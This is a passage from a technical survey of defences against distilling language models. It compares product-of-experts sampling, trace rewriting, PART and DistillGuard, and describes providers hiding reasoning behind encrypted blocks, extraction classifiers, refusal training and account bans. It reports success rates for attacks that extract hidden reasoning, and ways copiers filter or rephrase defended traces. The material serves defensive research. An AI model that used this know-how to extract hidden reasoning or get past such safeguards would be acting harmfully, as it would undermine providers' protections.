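This raises each of the two models' probabilities to a power and multiplies the results, hence the name Product-of-Experts. At $\gamma = 0$ the output is the teacher's, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the proxy's.

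Sampling complete outputs from this formula is impractical, so the defence applies it one token at a time. It runs the teacher and the proxy on the text so far, averages their log-probabilities with weights $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, divides by the temperature and samples the next token. This requires only a forward pass through each model, the ordinary calculation that turns text into predictions, so the defence doesn't need to differentiate a loss, store a gradient or keep a set of held-out traces.

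In the earlier example, after "7 × 12 = 84.", the teacher gives "Subtract", "Roughly" and "Tuesday" probabilities of 59%, 40% and 1%. If the proxy gives them 79.5%, 20% and 0.5%, then at $\gamma = 0.65$ the defended probabilities are 73%, 26% and 0.7%. Antidistillation sampling made "Subtract" less likely, whereas Product-of-Experts makes it more likely because the proxy was already likely to write it. Multiplication also helps keep nonsense unlikely, since a word needs some support from both models to keep a reasonable probability.

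In the example traces, the teacher's original reasoning is chatty and full of repeated checks, while the Product-of-Experts version tends to be a short, orderly solution. Sometimes it uses a different valid method. For one algebra problem, the original teacher first worked out a general formula for a function, whereas the defended teacher substituted the right numbers immediately. A language model rated the Product-of-Experts traces as easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling.

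It is less clear why training on such text should harm a student. Product-of-Experts and CALA both pull the teacher towards a proxy, while DOGe pushes it away, so at least one of these theories must be incomplete. Resemblance to the proxy's writing also wouldn't explain why the equal-weights student scored 39%, below its starting score of 43.5%. Broken traces are probably part of the reason. The crude filter that helped the copier by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling helped by 5.5 points against Product-of-Experts, so some of this defence's output must also contain stray scripts or long repeats.

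It is hard to tell which of the two defences protects better. The adaptive student's scores under the two defences differ by about one standard error on GSM8K and by less on MATH.

Neither rule is a best response to the adaptive student. Each comes from the provider's half of the game with the student's behaviour held fixed. Allouah and colleagues also analyse the full game, in which the provider anticipates the reweighting. There, the best teacher minimises

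$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)}\Big]$$

where $\beta$ is the student's selectivity at the solution. The exponential makes the most valuable outputs dominate this sum. A provider facing a selective copier should therefore worry about the few clean traces that slip through more than about the average trace. The experiments don't test a defence built on this formula.

### Computation per token

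Both defences run only forward passes during generation, since antidistillation sampling uses a finite-difference shortcut to avoid calculating gradients at that stage. Antidistillation sampling needs more passes, because it runs two copies of the proxy for every token, while Product-of-Experts runs one. If the computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, the totals for a 7-billion-parameter teacher are as follows.

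| Method | Proxy passes per token | Work with a 3-billion proxy | Work with a 1.5-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Product-of-Experts | 1 | 1.43× | 1.21× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 2 | 1.86× | 1.43× |

On GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues measured generation times of 1.64 times the undefended time for Product-of-Experts and 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling. Changing $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ doesn't change the number of passes, so a provider can save computation only by switching the defence off or using a smaller proxy.

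Two passes through a 3-billion-parameter proxy would add less than 1% to the computation of a teacher that uses 700 billion parameters per token. But a proxy that small might not resemble the student that a serious copier would train. Product-of-Experts has the additional problem that the weak proxy influences which tokens appear in the answer. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.65 or 0.75, so the proxy's log-probabilities had more weight than the teacher's. This reduced performance fairly little on GSM8K and MATH, but the loss would probably be much larger for a teacher that can do things no small model can.

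Allouah and colleagues tried the 1.5-billion-parameter proxy on GSM8K. At the old value of $\lambda$, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy to 21.4%. Roughly halving $\lambda$ restored it to 81.6%, with the adaptive student at 51.7%, almost the same result as with the larger proxy. Product-of-Experts still worked without adjustment, but both results were worse for the defender than with the larger proxy, as the teacher fell to 78.0% and the adaptive student rose to 52.9%.

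## Rewriting the reasoning after it is generated

Antidistillation sampling can ruin a solution because the teacher continues from text that includes the altered tokens. A provider can avoid this by having a second process edit the trace only after the teacher has finished both the trace and the answer, so the edits cannot affect how the teacher solves the problem.

The second process can still mistakenly change the answer, drop a step or add a false one. A trace-rewriting method therefore needs a way to keep the answer correct, as well as edits that impair a student model's learning more than a reader's understanding.

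### Telling a language model to spoil the trace

In their work on trace rewriting, Ma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, to rewrite the teacher's reasoning. The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The rewriter received each finished trace with one of two instructions.

The "semantic" instruction explicitly tells the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct final answer. The rewriter has to determine what makes a trace unhelpful.

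The "optimized" instruction came from an automated search. At each of five steps, another language model was given the earlier instructions and their scores and proposed three new ones, and the search added three variations on the best so far. To score an instruction, Ma and colleagues had the rewriter apply it to 100 GSM8K traces and trained three proxy students on the results. They measured how far the proxies' accuracy on another 100 problems fell below that of proxies trained on the original traces.

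The winning instruction is to restate the deductions in an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist would find hard to follow. In the baker's problem, "84 − 59 = 25" might become "deducting the disbursed units from the aggregate yield establishes a residual of 25" (an invented example). The instruction doesn't mention distillation or keeping the answer. The answer survives because a capable rewriter tends to keep it, so a provider would have to check that its own rewriter does.

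### Calculating the edit with a proxy student

Ma and colleagues also tried to compute the edit directly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If $E$ stands for the embeddings of a whole trace, the method looks for altered embeddings $E'$ that would make a proxy student as bad as possible at some held-out problems:

$$\max_{E'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; E')$$

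Here $\theta$ is the proxy's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss when it imitates the trace, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ is its loss on the held-out problems, and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. As in antidistillation sampling, a single training step approximates the whole of distillation.

The method shifts every value in the embeddings in the direction that raises the test loss. It repeats this ten times, keeping each value within 0.25 of the original, then replaces each altered embedding with the token whose embedding is nearest. Most tokens stay the same, but on GSM8K an average of more than 100 per trace changed. The method doesn't change the tokens of the final answer, but it can change numbers in the reasoning, so a step could become false while the answer stays right.

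This version needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. A version that needs less computation ignores the held-out problems and raises the proxy's loss on the trace itself, which makes the text hard for the proxy to predict. DOGe's training uses a similar idea. Another version adds random noise to the proxy's weights so the edit depends less on one exact proxy. Ma and colleagues also tried swapping just 30 tokens per trace, but no student lost more than 9.5 points.

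### What happened to the students

The table shows accuracy after training on each kind of trace. The last column is for MATH and the others are for GSM8K.

| Traces | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 44.2% |
| Semantic instruction | 91.2% | 9.6% | 17.5% | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Optimized instruction | 91.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 13.7% |
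| Gradient, cheap version | 88.8% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 24.1% |
| Gradient, full version | 88.8% | 19.9% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 32.3% |
| Gradient, noisy proxy | 88.8% | 15.0% | 41.4% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 63.6% | 7.9% | 19.6% | 30.5% | 23.8% |
| DOGe | 82.6% | 24.4% | 53.4% | 69.3% | 42.9% |

Both instructions harmed the students far more than any of the gradient-based edits did, and the gradient version that uses less compute harmed every student more than the full version. Ma and colleagues leave explaining the gap between instructions and gradients to later work. The teacher's score had to stay the same in the three gradient rows because those methods can't change the answer.

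With the optimized instruction, the teacher's answers are 28 points more accurate than with antidistillation sampling, and all three students do worse. It therefore hardly matters that the two methods weren't compared at matched teacher accuracy. However, antidistillation sampling was run at only one setting, and a milder one would have reduced the teacher's accuracy less. DOGe did little harm to the students, consistent with the small losses two other groups had found.

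Ma and colleagues claim that stronger students suffer more from the rewritten traces, perhaps because they learn the corrupted patterns more effectively. Stronger students do lose more points, with losses of 24, 49 and 61 for the three students in the table. But they also score higher after clean distillation, and as a share of those scores the losses are similar, at 80%, 85% and 82%.

These scores are also too low for any sensible copier to accept. Dao and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-3B at 43.5% before distillation, so the defence removes the whole gain from distillation but leaves the model no worse than it started. A copier would also reject the result for Qwen3-4B, which fell from 95.3% before distillation to 43.9% after training on the rewritten GSM8K traces. Qwen3-4B was already more accurate than the teacher, so nobody would have wanted to distil this teacher into it for school mathematics.

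The results were less one-sided on general-knowledge tests. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B lost 13.0 points with rewriting and 14.6 with antidistillation sampling. On MMLU-Pro, the smallest student scored 11.0% with rewriting, and the other two scored 17% and 18%. Guessing would give 10%, so Ma and colleagues' claim that rewriting brings students close to guessing holds only for the smallest.

Rewriting can also plant a watermark, a hidden association between a trigger phrase and a response, which the provider can later look for in a suspect model. Finding the watermark can help to prove that copying took place, but the watermark does not prevent copying.

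### Whose accuracy improved?

With the optimized instruction, the teacher's reported score rose from 64.8% to 87.1% on MATH and from 29.7% to 64.4% on MMLU-Pro. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter correcting the teacher's errors. The higher scores therefore reflect the combined output of a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a rewriter about 17 times its size, rather than any improvement in the teacher itself.

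They tested other pairings on GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student:

| Teacher | Rewriter | Answers, before → after rewriting | Student, original → rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

The improvement disappears when the rewriter is no stronger than the teacher. A provider defending its best model has no stronger model to use as a rewriter, and if it had one, it could get the better answers by serving that model directly. The last two rows are therefore the better basis for planning. Their results are still good for the defender, since the answers lose less than a point and the student stays below its starting score.

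Part of the large gains may also come from a limit on the length of the traces. Ma and colleagues let the teacher write at most 2,048 tokens on these tests, and a reasoning model that often double-checks its work can easily reach that limit before it finishes. The rewriter may sometimes have been finishing solutions that the limit had cut off, which a customer of a service with a normal limit would not need.

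Ma and colleagues tested whether the rewriting step is necessary by telling the teacher to write obscurely from the start, with nearly the same instruction. Students trained on these traces stayed within about 3 points of those trained on the originals. The obscure vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to cause the damage, unless the teacher mostly ignored the instruction while reasoning. Rewriting may do more damage because a model restating a finished solution can skip small steps that a model still solving the problem needs.

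Training students on the rewritten traces, which were long technical prose, worked little better than training them on the final answers alone. Students scored 5.9%, 8.6% and 13.6% on GSM8K after training on the traces, compared with 4.2%, 5.2% and 6.1% after training on only the answers.

### PART keeps the content and changes the order

Reasoning rewritten to confuse non-specialists can also confuse paying customers. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to find edits that would barely bother readers. Their method, PART, makes two changes to each trace and leaves the final answer unchanged.

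It first removes self-talk, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "let me check", and turns those passages into plain statements. The argument for this starts from how strongly each token affects training. For a token $y$ to which the student gives probability $p_y$, the squared size of the gradient on the student's logits is

$$\lVert\nabla_z \mathcal{L}\rVert^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i^2$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position. If the next token is "84" and the student gives it a probability of 95%, the squared errors in the two probabilities add up to 0.005. If the next token is "Wait" and the student gives it only 5%, they add up to 1.8, about 360 times as much. Ding and colleagues found that many of the tokens that students predict badly are self-talk, and that these tokens stay harder to predict than average throughout training. They think such words give a reader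 almost no information, so a provider can disturb the training by deleting them without making the text much less useful.

The gradient argument is incomplete, because if the words carried no information for the student either, deleting them would remove noise and might help it. Deletion more likely does harm because "Wait" often comes just before the model checks its work, and a student that never sees the word may not pick up the habit. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite replaces a model's decision to check its result again with a remark that verification is necessary, so the reader still learns that a check was needed, but the student no longer sees a model deciding to make one.

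PART then moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. This is how the baker's problem might look, in an invented wording:

| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | "Okay, 7 trays of 12. 7 × 12 = 84. Wait, 59 are sold, so 84 − 59 = 25." |
| After PART | "There are 25 rolls left. The baker fills 7 trays of 12, and 7 × 12 = 84. With 59 sold, 84 − 59 = 25." |

A reader can easily follow the second version, since mathematicians routinely state a lemma before its proof. But a language model does only a fixed amount of computation per token, and it relies on the text it has already written for intermediate results. A student trained on the second version learns to write "25" before it has multiplied or subtracted anything. On a new problem, it will often guess the wrong result and base the calculation that follows on it.

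Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o make both edits on a set of traces, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to imitate the edits. It processes each trace in segments, adding about 4% to the computation of a teacher like DeepSeek-R1. In their user study, most participants judged the edited traces about as informative as the originals.

### Students of up to 32 billion parameters

The tests of DOGe, CALA and antidistillation sampling had mostly used students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues used students of up to 32 billion and trained them on public collections of long reasoning traces. The table shows results for a collection of about 17,000 traces. The average covers MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), AIME 2024 (a 30-problem competition), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (science questions).

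| Student | AIME 2024, original → PART | Average, original → PART | Share of average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0% → 8.8% | 32.4% → 25.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.7% → 22.1% | 49.9% → 42.3% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.0% → 12.3% | 46.0% → 35.8% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.8% → 25.8% | 60.8% → 49.8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.2% → 46.9% | 69.8% → 63.7% | 9% |

Every student lost accuracy on every test, which is more consistent than most results for other defences. However, the losses were much smaller than those from trace rewriting, and the largest student lost the smallest share of its accuracy. Its drop on AIME was about two problems. A well-funded laboratory would probably train a student larger than 32 billion parameters, and the table gives little reason to expect the protection to grow with size. All the students tested were Qwen models.

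Without the students' scores from before distillation, we can't calculate R, the share of the gain that PART removes. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 89.7% on MATH-500 with the edited traces, compared with 92.7% with the originals, so a copier would probably keep the student. Ding and colleagues report results only for the two edits combined, so a provider can't tell whether removing self-talk is worth doing without the reordering.

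More data doesn't easily make up for the edits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6% after training on about 114,000 traces edited by the small model, compared with 49.9% after training on 17,000 original traces. The two collections differ in more than size, but Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern when they drew samples of different sizes from the larger collection.

### DistillGuard's nine configurations

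Jiang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about output-level defences using DistillGuard, a framework for testing them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate thinking mode switched off, so it wrote its steps in its ordinary response. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on responses to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 general requests.

The nine configurations fall into three groups. In the first, another model paraphrases each response, with low, medium or high freedom to change it. In the second, the provider replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of the responses with plausible wrong ones that the teacher writes on request. In the third, the provider withholds information by removing the reasoning or by cutting responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang tested the students on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 short programming tasks) and MT-Bench (80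 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10).

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrase, low | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 |
| Paraphrase, high | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| 5% wrong responses | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
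| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
| 512 tokens at most | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| 1,024 tokens at most | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 |

The only result that stands out is that removing the reasoning cut the student's MATH-500 score by more than half, to a level that Jiang describes as substantially worse than before distillation. Removing it had no such effect on programming, where the finished code is itself the worked solution. The wrong responses lowered the conversation scores a little more at each step but barely changed the mathematics scores, even though the provider would be deliberately giving wrong answers to almost a third of its customers' requests. Most of the differences in the MATH-500 column are no more than three or four points, which could easily be due to chance on a test of 500 problems.

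The result for removed reasoning also calls for caution. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang treats as the loss of accuracy that customers would see. But hiding the steps of a finished solution can't make its answer wrong. Either the edit lost or garbled many of the answers, or the teacher had to answer without working the problems out. In both cases, the experiment overstates the harm to customers. It may also overstate the protection, because the student trained on many bad answers.

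Paraphrasing achieved so little because it left the steps of each solution and their order unchanged, so the student could still learn them. For example, a paraphrase of the baker's solution might read "Seven trays of 12 make 84 rolls, and taking away the 59 sold leaves 25." The paraphraser in these experiments was also a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that the copier was training. It may have put the teacher's solutions into the student's own style, which would make them easier to learn. Paraphrasing also made the teacher's answers worse for customers, lowering its HumanEval+ score by 9 to 12%, apparently because the paraphraser sometimes broke the code.

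### How both sets of results can hold

Jiang suggests that any edit will preserve the training value of a response if it keeps the answer correct and the meaning roughly the same, but stresses that this is an observation from one setting, not a proof. PART is a counterexample to the general claim. It edits lightly enough that 91% of the original text segments still closely match something in the edited trace, yet its students lost accuracy on every test. Training value seems to depend on whether the student can still learn to produce each step from the ones before it. Paraphrasing keeps the steps in order, PART reverses some of them, and the obscure rewriting by gpt-oss-120b may leave some out.

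Even paraphrasing can break the chain of reasoning if it shortens the text. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a study of how students pick up unwanted traits from a teacher, had the student model paraphrase the teacher's outputs before training on them. The student scored 78% in mathematics with the original outputs, 73% when it paraphrased them a few paragraphs at a time, and 53% when it paraphrased each output in a single pass, which tended to shorten the text. The paper attributes the drop to paraphrasing overwriting some of the teacher's ways of reasoning. DistillGuard's responses came from a teacher with its thinking mode off, so there was probably less for a paraphraser to cut.

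DistillGuard's student also seems to have gained much less from its teacher than PART's did, which left less for a defence to remove. Ding and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on MATH-500. It scored 83.1% after training on the original long traces and 70.9% after training on PART's versions. In DistillGuard it scored 67.8% with no defence, although the training and tests weren't identical. Jiang doesn't report the student's score before distillation, so it may not have gained anything. That would also explain why replacing 30% of the responses with wrong ones made so little difference.

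DistillGuard's programming results don't hold for harder programming problems. HumanEval+ problems require short functions, and the student already solved more than nine in ten. On LiveCodeBench, which requires planning longer solutions, PART lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 55.6% to 44.0%.

Some of the gap may come from how the students trained. Ma and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0005 for four passes through the data, the same settings as in the original tests of antidistillation sampling. Jiang used 0.0002 for three passes, and Ding and colleagues used 0.00003 for three passes with most of their students. The fine-tuning methods also differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but larger steps generally overwrite more of what a model could already do. This may partly explain why the Llama student ended at 8.6%, far below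 its starting score. A copier who trained with smaller steps might lose less. Separating this from the effect of the edits would require testing plain paraphrasing, PART and the obscure rewriting on the same long traces, with the same student and training settings.

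## Withholding the reasoning and guarding it

The large closed services mostly hide their models' full reasoning traces rather than rewriting them for display. They show customers a short summary, the final answer and any tool use. OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes this as the content the company's users normally see.

For the baker's problem, a summary might read "Worked out how many rolls the baker made, then took away the number sold". The answer is still 25, but customers can't check the steps, and a copier gets a rough description of the method instead of the worked steps.

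### An encrypted record that the customer sends back

Hiding the trace causes a problem when the model needs its earlier reasoning. Suppose the baker's sales are in a spreadsheet on the customer's computer. The model calculates that there were 84 rolls, then pauses and calls the customer's software to look up the sales. The software's reply reaches the service as a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to reconstruct its plan from the visible text and perhaps redo the multiplication.

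Instead of storing the reasoning on its own servers, OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with each request (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Anthropic's equivalent is a "thinking block" with a signature, a code that lets the service check where the block came from and whether the customer may still use it.

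Encryption stops the customer from reading the reasoning record, but the model still has to be able to read it, so the provider must also control which models can use a record, in which conversations, and what they write afterwards. Independent researchers, and OpenAI in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, reported in 2026 that hidden reasoning had been recoverable from commercial services. Providers have since changed their systems.

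### Anthropic's limits on moving reasoning

Anthropic's post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes changes including limits on where customers can reuse reasoning, a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and penalties for accounts that keep trying.

The limits on reuse apply to newer models, starting with Claude Fable 5.1. Each model can read its own blocks and those of a fixed set of other models. Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5, for example, but not vice versa. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking*, the service checks whether the current model may read a returned block. If it may not, the service drops the block without an error message and the model continues without that reasoning. The French technology site KultureGeek points out in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* that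 the restriction keeps new traces away from older models with weaker protections.

The service also checks whether anything before the block has changed, including earlier messages, the list of available tools and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A change invalidates every block that comes after it. For example, if a conversation consists of question 1, block A, answer 1, question 2, block B and answer 2, changing answer 1 invalidates block B but not block A.

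| What the customer changes | Blocks that remain valid |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B |
| Question 2 | A |
| Question 1 | None |
| The system prompt | None |

The customer can choose whether the service rejects the request with an error or drops the invalid blocks and continues. This check can affect legitimate software, since a developer who shortens old messages to save money, for instance, would lose all the reasoning that followed them. KultureGeek reports that some customers had to adapt their software. Anthropic applies the check by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, while the restriction on which models can read a block applies to every account. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also limits the use of a trace to the organisation that made the original request.

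### The classifier and its false positives

A classifier here is a separate model that estimates whether a request is an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune describes Anthropic's classifier as having two stages. In the usual two-stage design, a fast classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one, so the slower one runs on only a small share of requests. Anthropic had internal and external testers try to get past its classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

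Anthropic claims that the system wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate uses. It also rates the system as about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can produce many mistakes when extraction attempts are rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attempt and the classifier caught 95% of them (both numbers are invented), it would stop 950 attempts in a million requests. It would also stop about 1,000 legitimate requests, roughly half of everything it blocked. The mistakes would probably fall mostly on customers whose requests look like extraction, such as developers trying to find out why a model went wrong.

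### Bans, caps and charges for blocked requests

A copier who fails can rephrase the request and try again, perhaps from another account. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, including similar wording, shared payment methods and the pace of requests. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. It also caps the usage of persistent abusers.

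Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds. KultureGeek reports that it does this only where it puts the filter's error rate below 0.1%. If every attempt costs $c$ and a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose each attempt to extract a reasoning trace costs 2 cents and 1% of attempts succeed. Collecting 100,000 traces costs $2,000 if blocked requests are free, and $200,000 if the provider charges full price for them. The higher price might deter a small team, but a large laboratory could probably afford it, so charges work best together with bans. Legitimate customers would also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

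### What a cut of 90 to 99% leaves

Anthropic cites "early evidence" that distillers harvested around 90 to 99% less data because of its new methods. The Straits Times quotes the same claim in terms of reasoning tokens, with the number extracted "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

The range is wide, because a 90% cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Nathan Lambert estimated that the campaigns Anthropic alleged in February involved 150 to 400 billion tokens. Cutting that by 90% would leave 15 to 40 billion, which is more than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1, while cutting it by 99% would leave less, at 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough, since Lambert counted whole exchanges and Anthropic's claim is about reasoning tokens.

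The measurement comes from Anthropic, and nobody independent has audited it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its figures from before and after the change would both omit any copier it has never noticed. KultureGeek notes that a fall in extraction on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that copiers have given up, because they may have moved to another provider.

Anthropic says the measures cost it significant revenue and that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Copiers pay for what they use, so a provider loses business by blocking them and has some reason to tolerate suspicious customers. The claim of lost revenue therefore modestly supports Anthropic's account, although the company published the figure itself.

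### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI announced similar protections on 20 November 2026 for two models released that week, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It trained the models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. The method was adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on attacks designed to defeat it.

Classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs. The output classifiers also examine the arguments that a model passes to tools before the customer's software receives them, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a developer's note on the announcement. In the baker's example, these arguments would be the details of the request to look up the day's sales, which a check limited to the final answer would miss.

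OpenAI also restricts the reuse of reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it drops earlier reasoning if the customer has edited the preceding conversation, switched to a lower model version, or changed the user account or organisation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

OpenAI also takes action against accounts that it links to unauthorised distillation. Over the year, it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked increase from the summer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that OpenAI shares the warning signs it finds with other providers, which could make it harder for a copier to switch services.

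### The fall in extraction success

OpenAI tested the protections with automated attackers that adapted their attempts and had no access to the model's internals. The results combine attacks by six models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on a Chinese technology site. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under the updated ones. The table's last column is calculated from the rates in the table.

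| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts needed for 17,000 traces, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 31,000 → 8.5 million |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 74,000 → 1.9 million |

Ding and colleagues used two collections of traces to train student models on long reasoning, and the smaller had about 17,000 traces. The calculation assumes that each successful attempt yields one complete trace and that a real copier succeeds as often as OpenAI's automated attackers did. A more skilful copier might need fewer attempts.

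Reasoning from an earlier request used to be easier to extract than reasoning from the current one, but since the changes it has been harder. Restrictions on reuse may explain this, because they can stop a customer from bringing old reasoning into a new setting but can't protect reasoning the model is producing for the current request. To protect that, the provider has to rely on the model's refusals, the classifiers and action against accounts.

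Neither rate would be low enough by itself to stop a very large campaign. The three campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February involved about 16 million exchanges in total, more than either total in the table. But at a success rate of 0.9%, a copier fails about 110 times for every trace it obtains, and each failure gives the provider another chance to notice the account. If 16 million attempts were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would make about 670 attempts and obtain six traces. A provider that banned accounts after 50 failed attempts would limit most of them to at most one trace.

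The two companies' rates measure different things, so they aren't evidence that either company's protections are better. OpenAI measured the share of attempts that succeeded in a test it designed. Anthropic estimated how much reasoning real copiers took from its service, and that amount would also fall if copiers tried less often. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting that their defences work, and outsiders would need access to OpenAI's test and Anthropic's traffic to check the results.

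### Why no single measure can take the credit

OpenAI's protections include both changes to the model and controls on its outputs. Refusal training changes the weights, while output classifiers control what the service sends without changing them. Input classifiers and restrictions on reuse act earlier, by limiting what reaches the model.

An overall success rate doesn't show how much each layer contributes. If the model refuses 90% of extraction attempts and the classifiers stop 90% of the rest, 1% get through. The same share would get through if the model refused 50% and the classifiers stopped 98% of the rest. A provider that copied only the refusal training would let through 10% of attempts in the first case and 50% in the second.

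These calculations assume that the classifiers catch attempts the model fails to refuse as reliably as they catch other attempts. But an unusual request that gets past the model may get past the classifiers too, especially if the developer trained both on the same kinds of attack.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also differ in their underlying models, so the newer one might resist extraction better or worse for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. To separate the effects, OpenAI could run the same attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers switched off, and on GPT-6 Astra with the new classifiers switched on. Until someone publishes such a test, the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is evidence for the whole package but not for model training or output controls separately. The same applies to Anthropic's estimate, because the company introduced its limits, classifiers and account penalties within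 a few months of each other.

### Stopping extraction leaves the visible output

An extraction test measures whether an attacker obtains the hidden trace, not what a student model learns from the answer, the summary and the tool use that every customer can see. Even if extraction never succeeded, someone copying the model could train on that visible material.

Suppose a student scores 40% before distillation, 52% after training on visible output and 60% after training on the exact traces (invented figures). Even perfect protection of the traces would leave the student at 52%, so R, the share of the gain that the defence removes, could not exceed 40%, however low the extraction rate. In OpenAI's own study, students that also trained on exact traces generally did better at cybersecurity than those that trained on visible content alone, so hiding the traces does reduce what a copier gains.

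The protection gained by hiding a model's reasoning depends on the task. It is small when the answer itself contains the method, as in DistillGuard's programming tests. When a model works through a long task with tools, its visible actions also show how to do the task, even if the reasons for them stay hidden.

A copier can ask for explanations just as customers do. The model can write out the baker's arithmetic in its answer without revealing its hidden trace. Blocking such requests would also block ordinary teaching, so a service that keeps its false-positive rate below 0.1% has to let nearly all of them through.

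An explanation written for a reader usually leaves out the model's false starts, its checks and its reasons for choosing one method over another. Hiding the trace protects those parts best, and they probably matter more on a competition problem than on the baker's problem. To make the explanation itself poor training data, a provider has to alter the text its customers read.

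## How the defences fare against an attacker who adapts

Most tests so far used a copier who trained once on the teacher's outputs without altering them. A real copier can inspect the data and discard the bad parts, have another model rephrase the rest, and keep training the student after distillation. Earlier experiments hinted at how much adapting helps. Students recovered most of the performance they had lost to a Nasty Teacher, a student that gave useful traces more weight undid much of the effect of antidistillation sampling, and discarding the most surprising traces weakened CALA.

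### Spotting the damage and filtering it out

Filtering works only if some traces are worse than others and the copier can tell which. With antidistillation sampling, the worse traces are easy to identify. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured the visible damage in traces for 2,470 MATH problems, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher. They called a trace degenerate if one token repeated at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats. Of the defended traces, 59.5% were degenerate, compared with 1.0% of the undefended ones.

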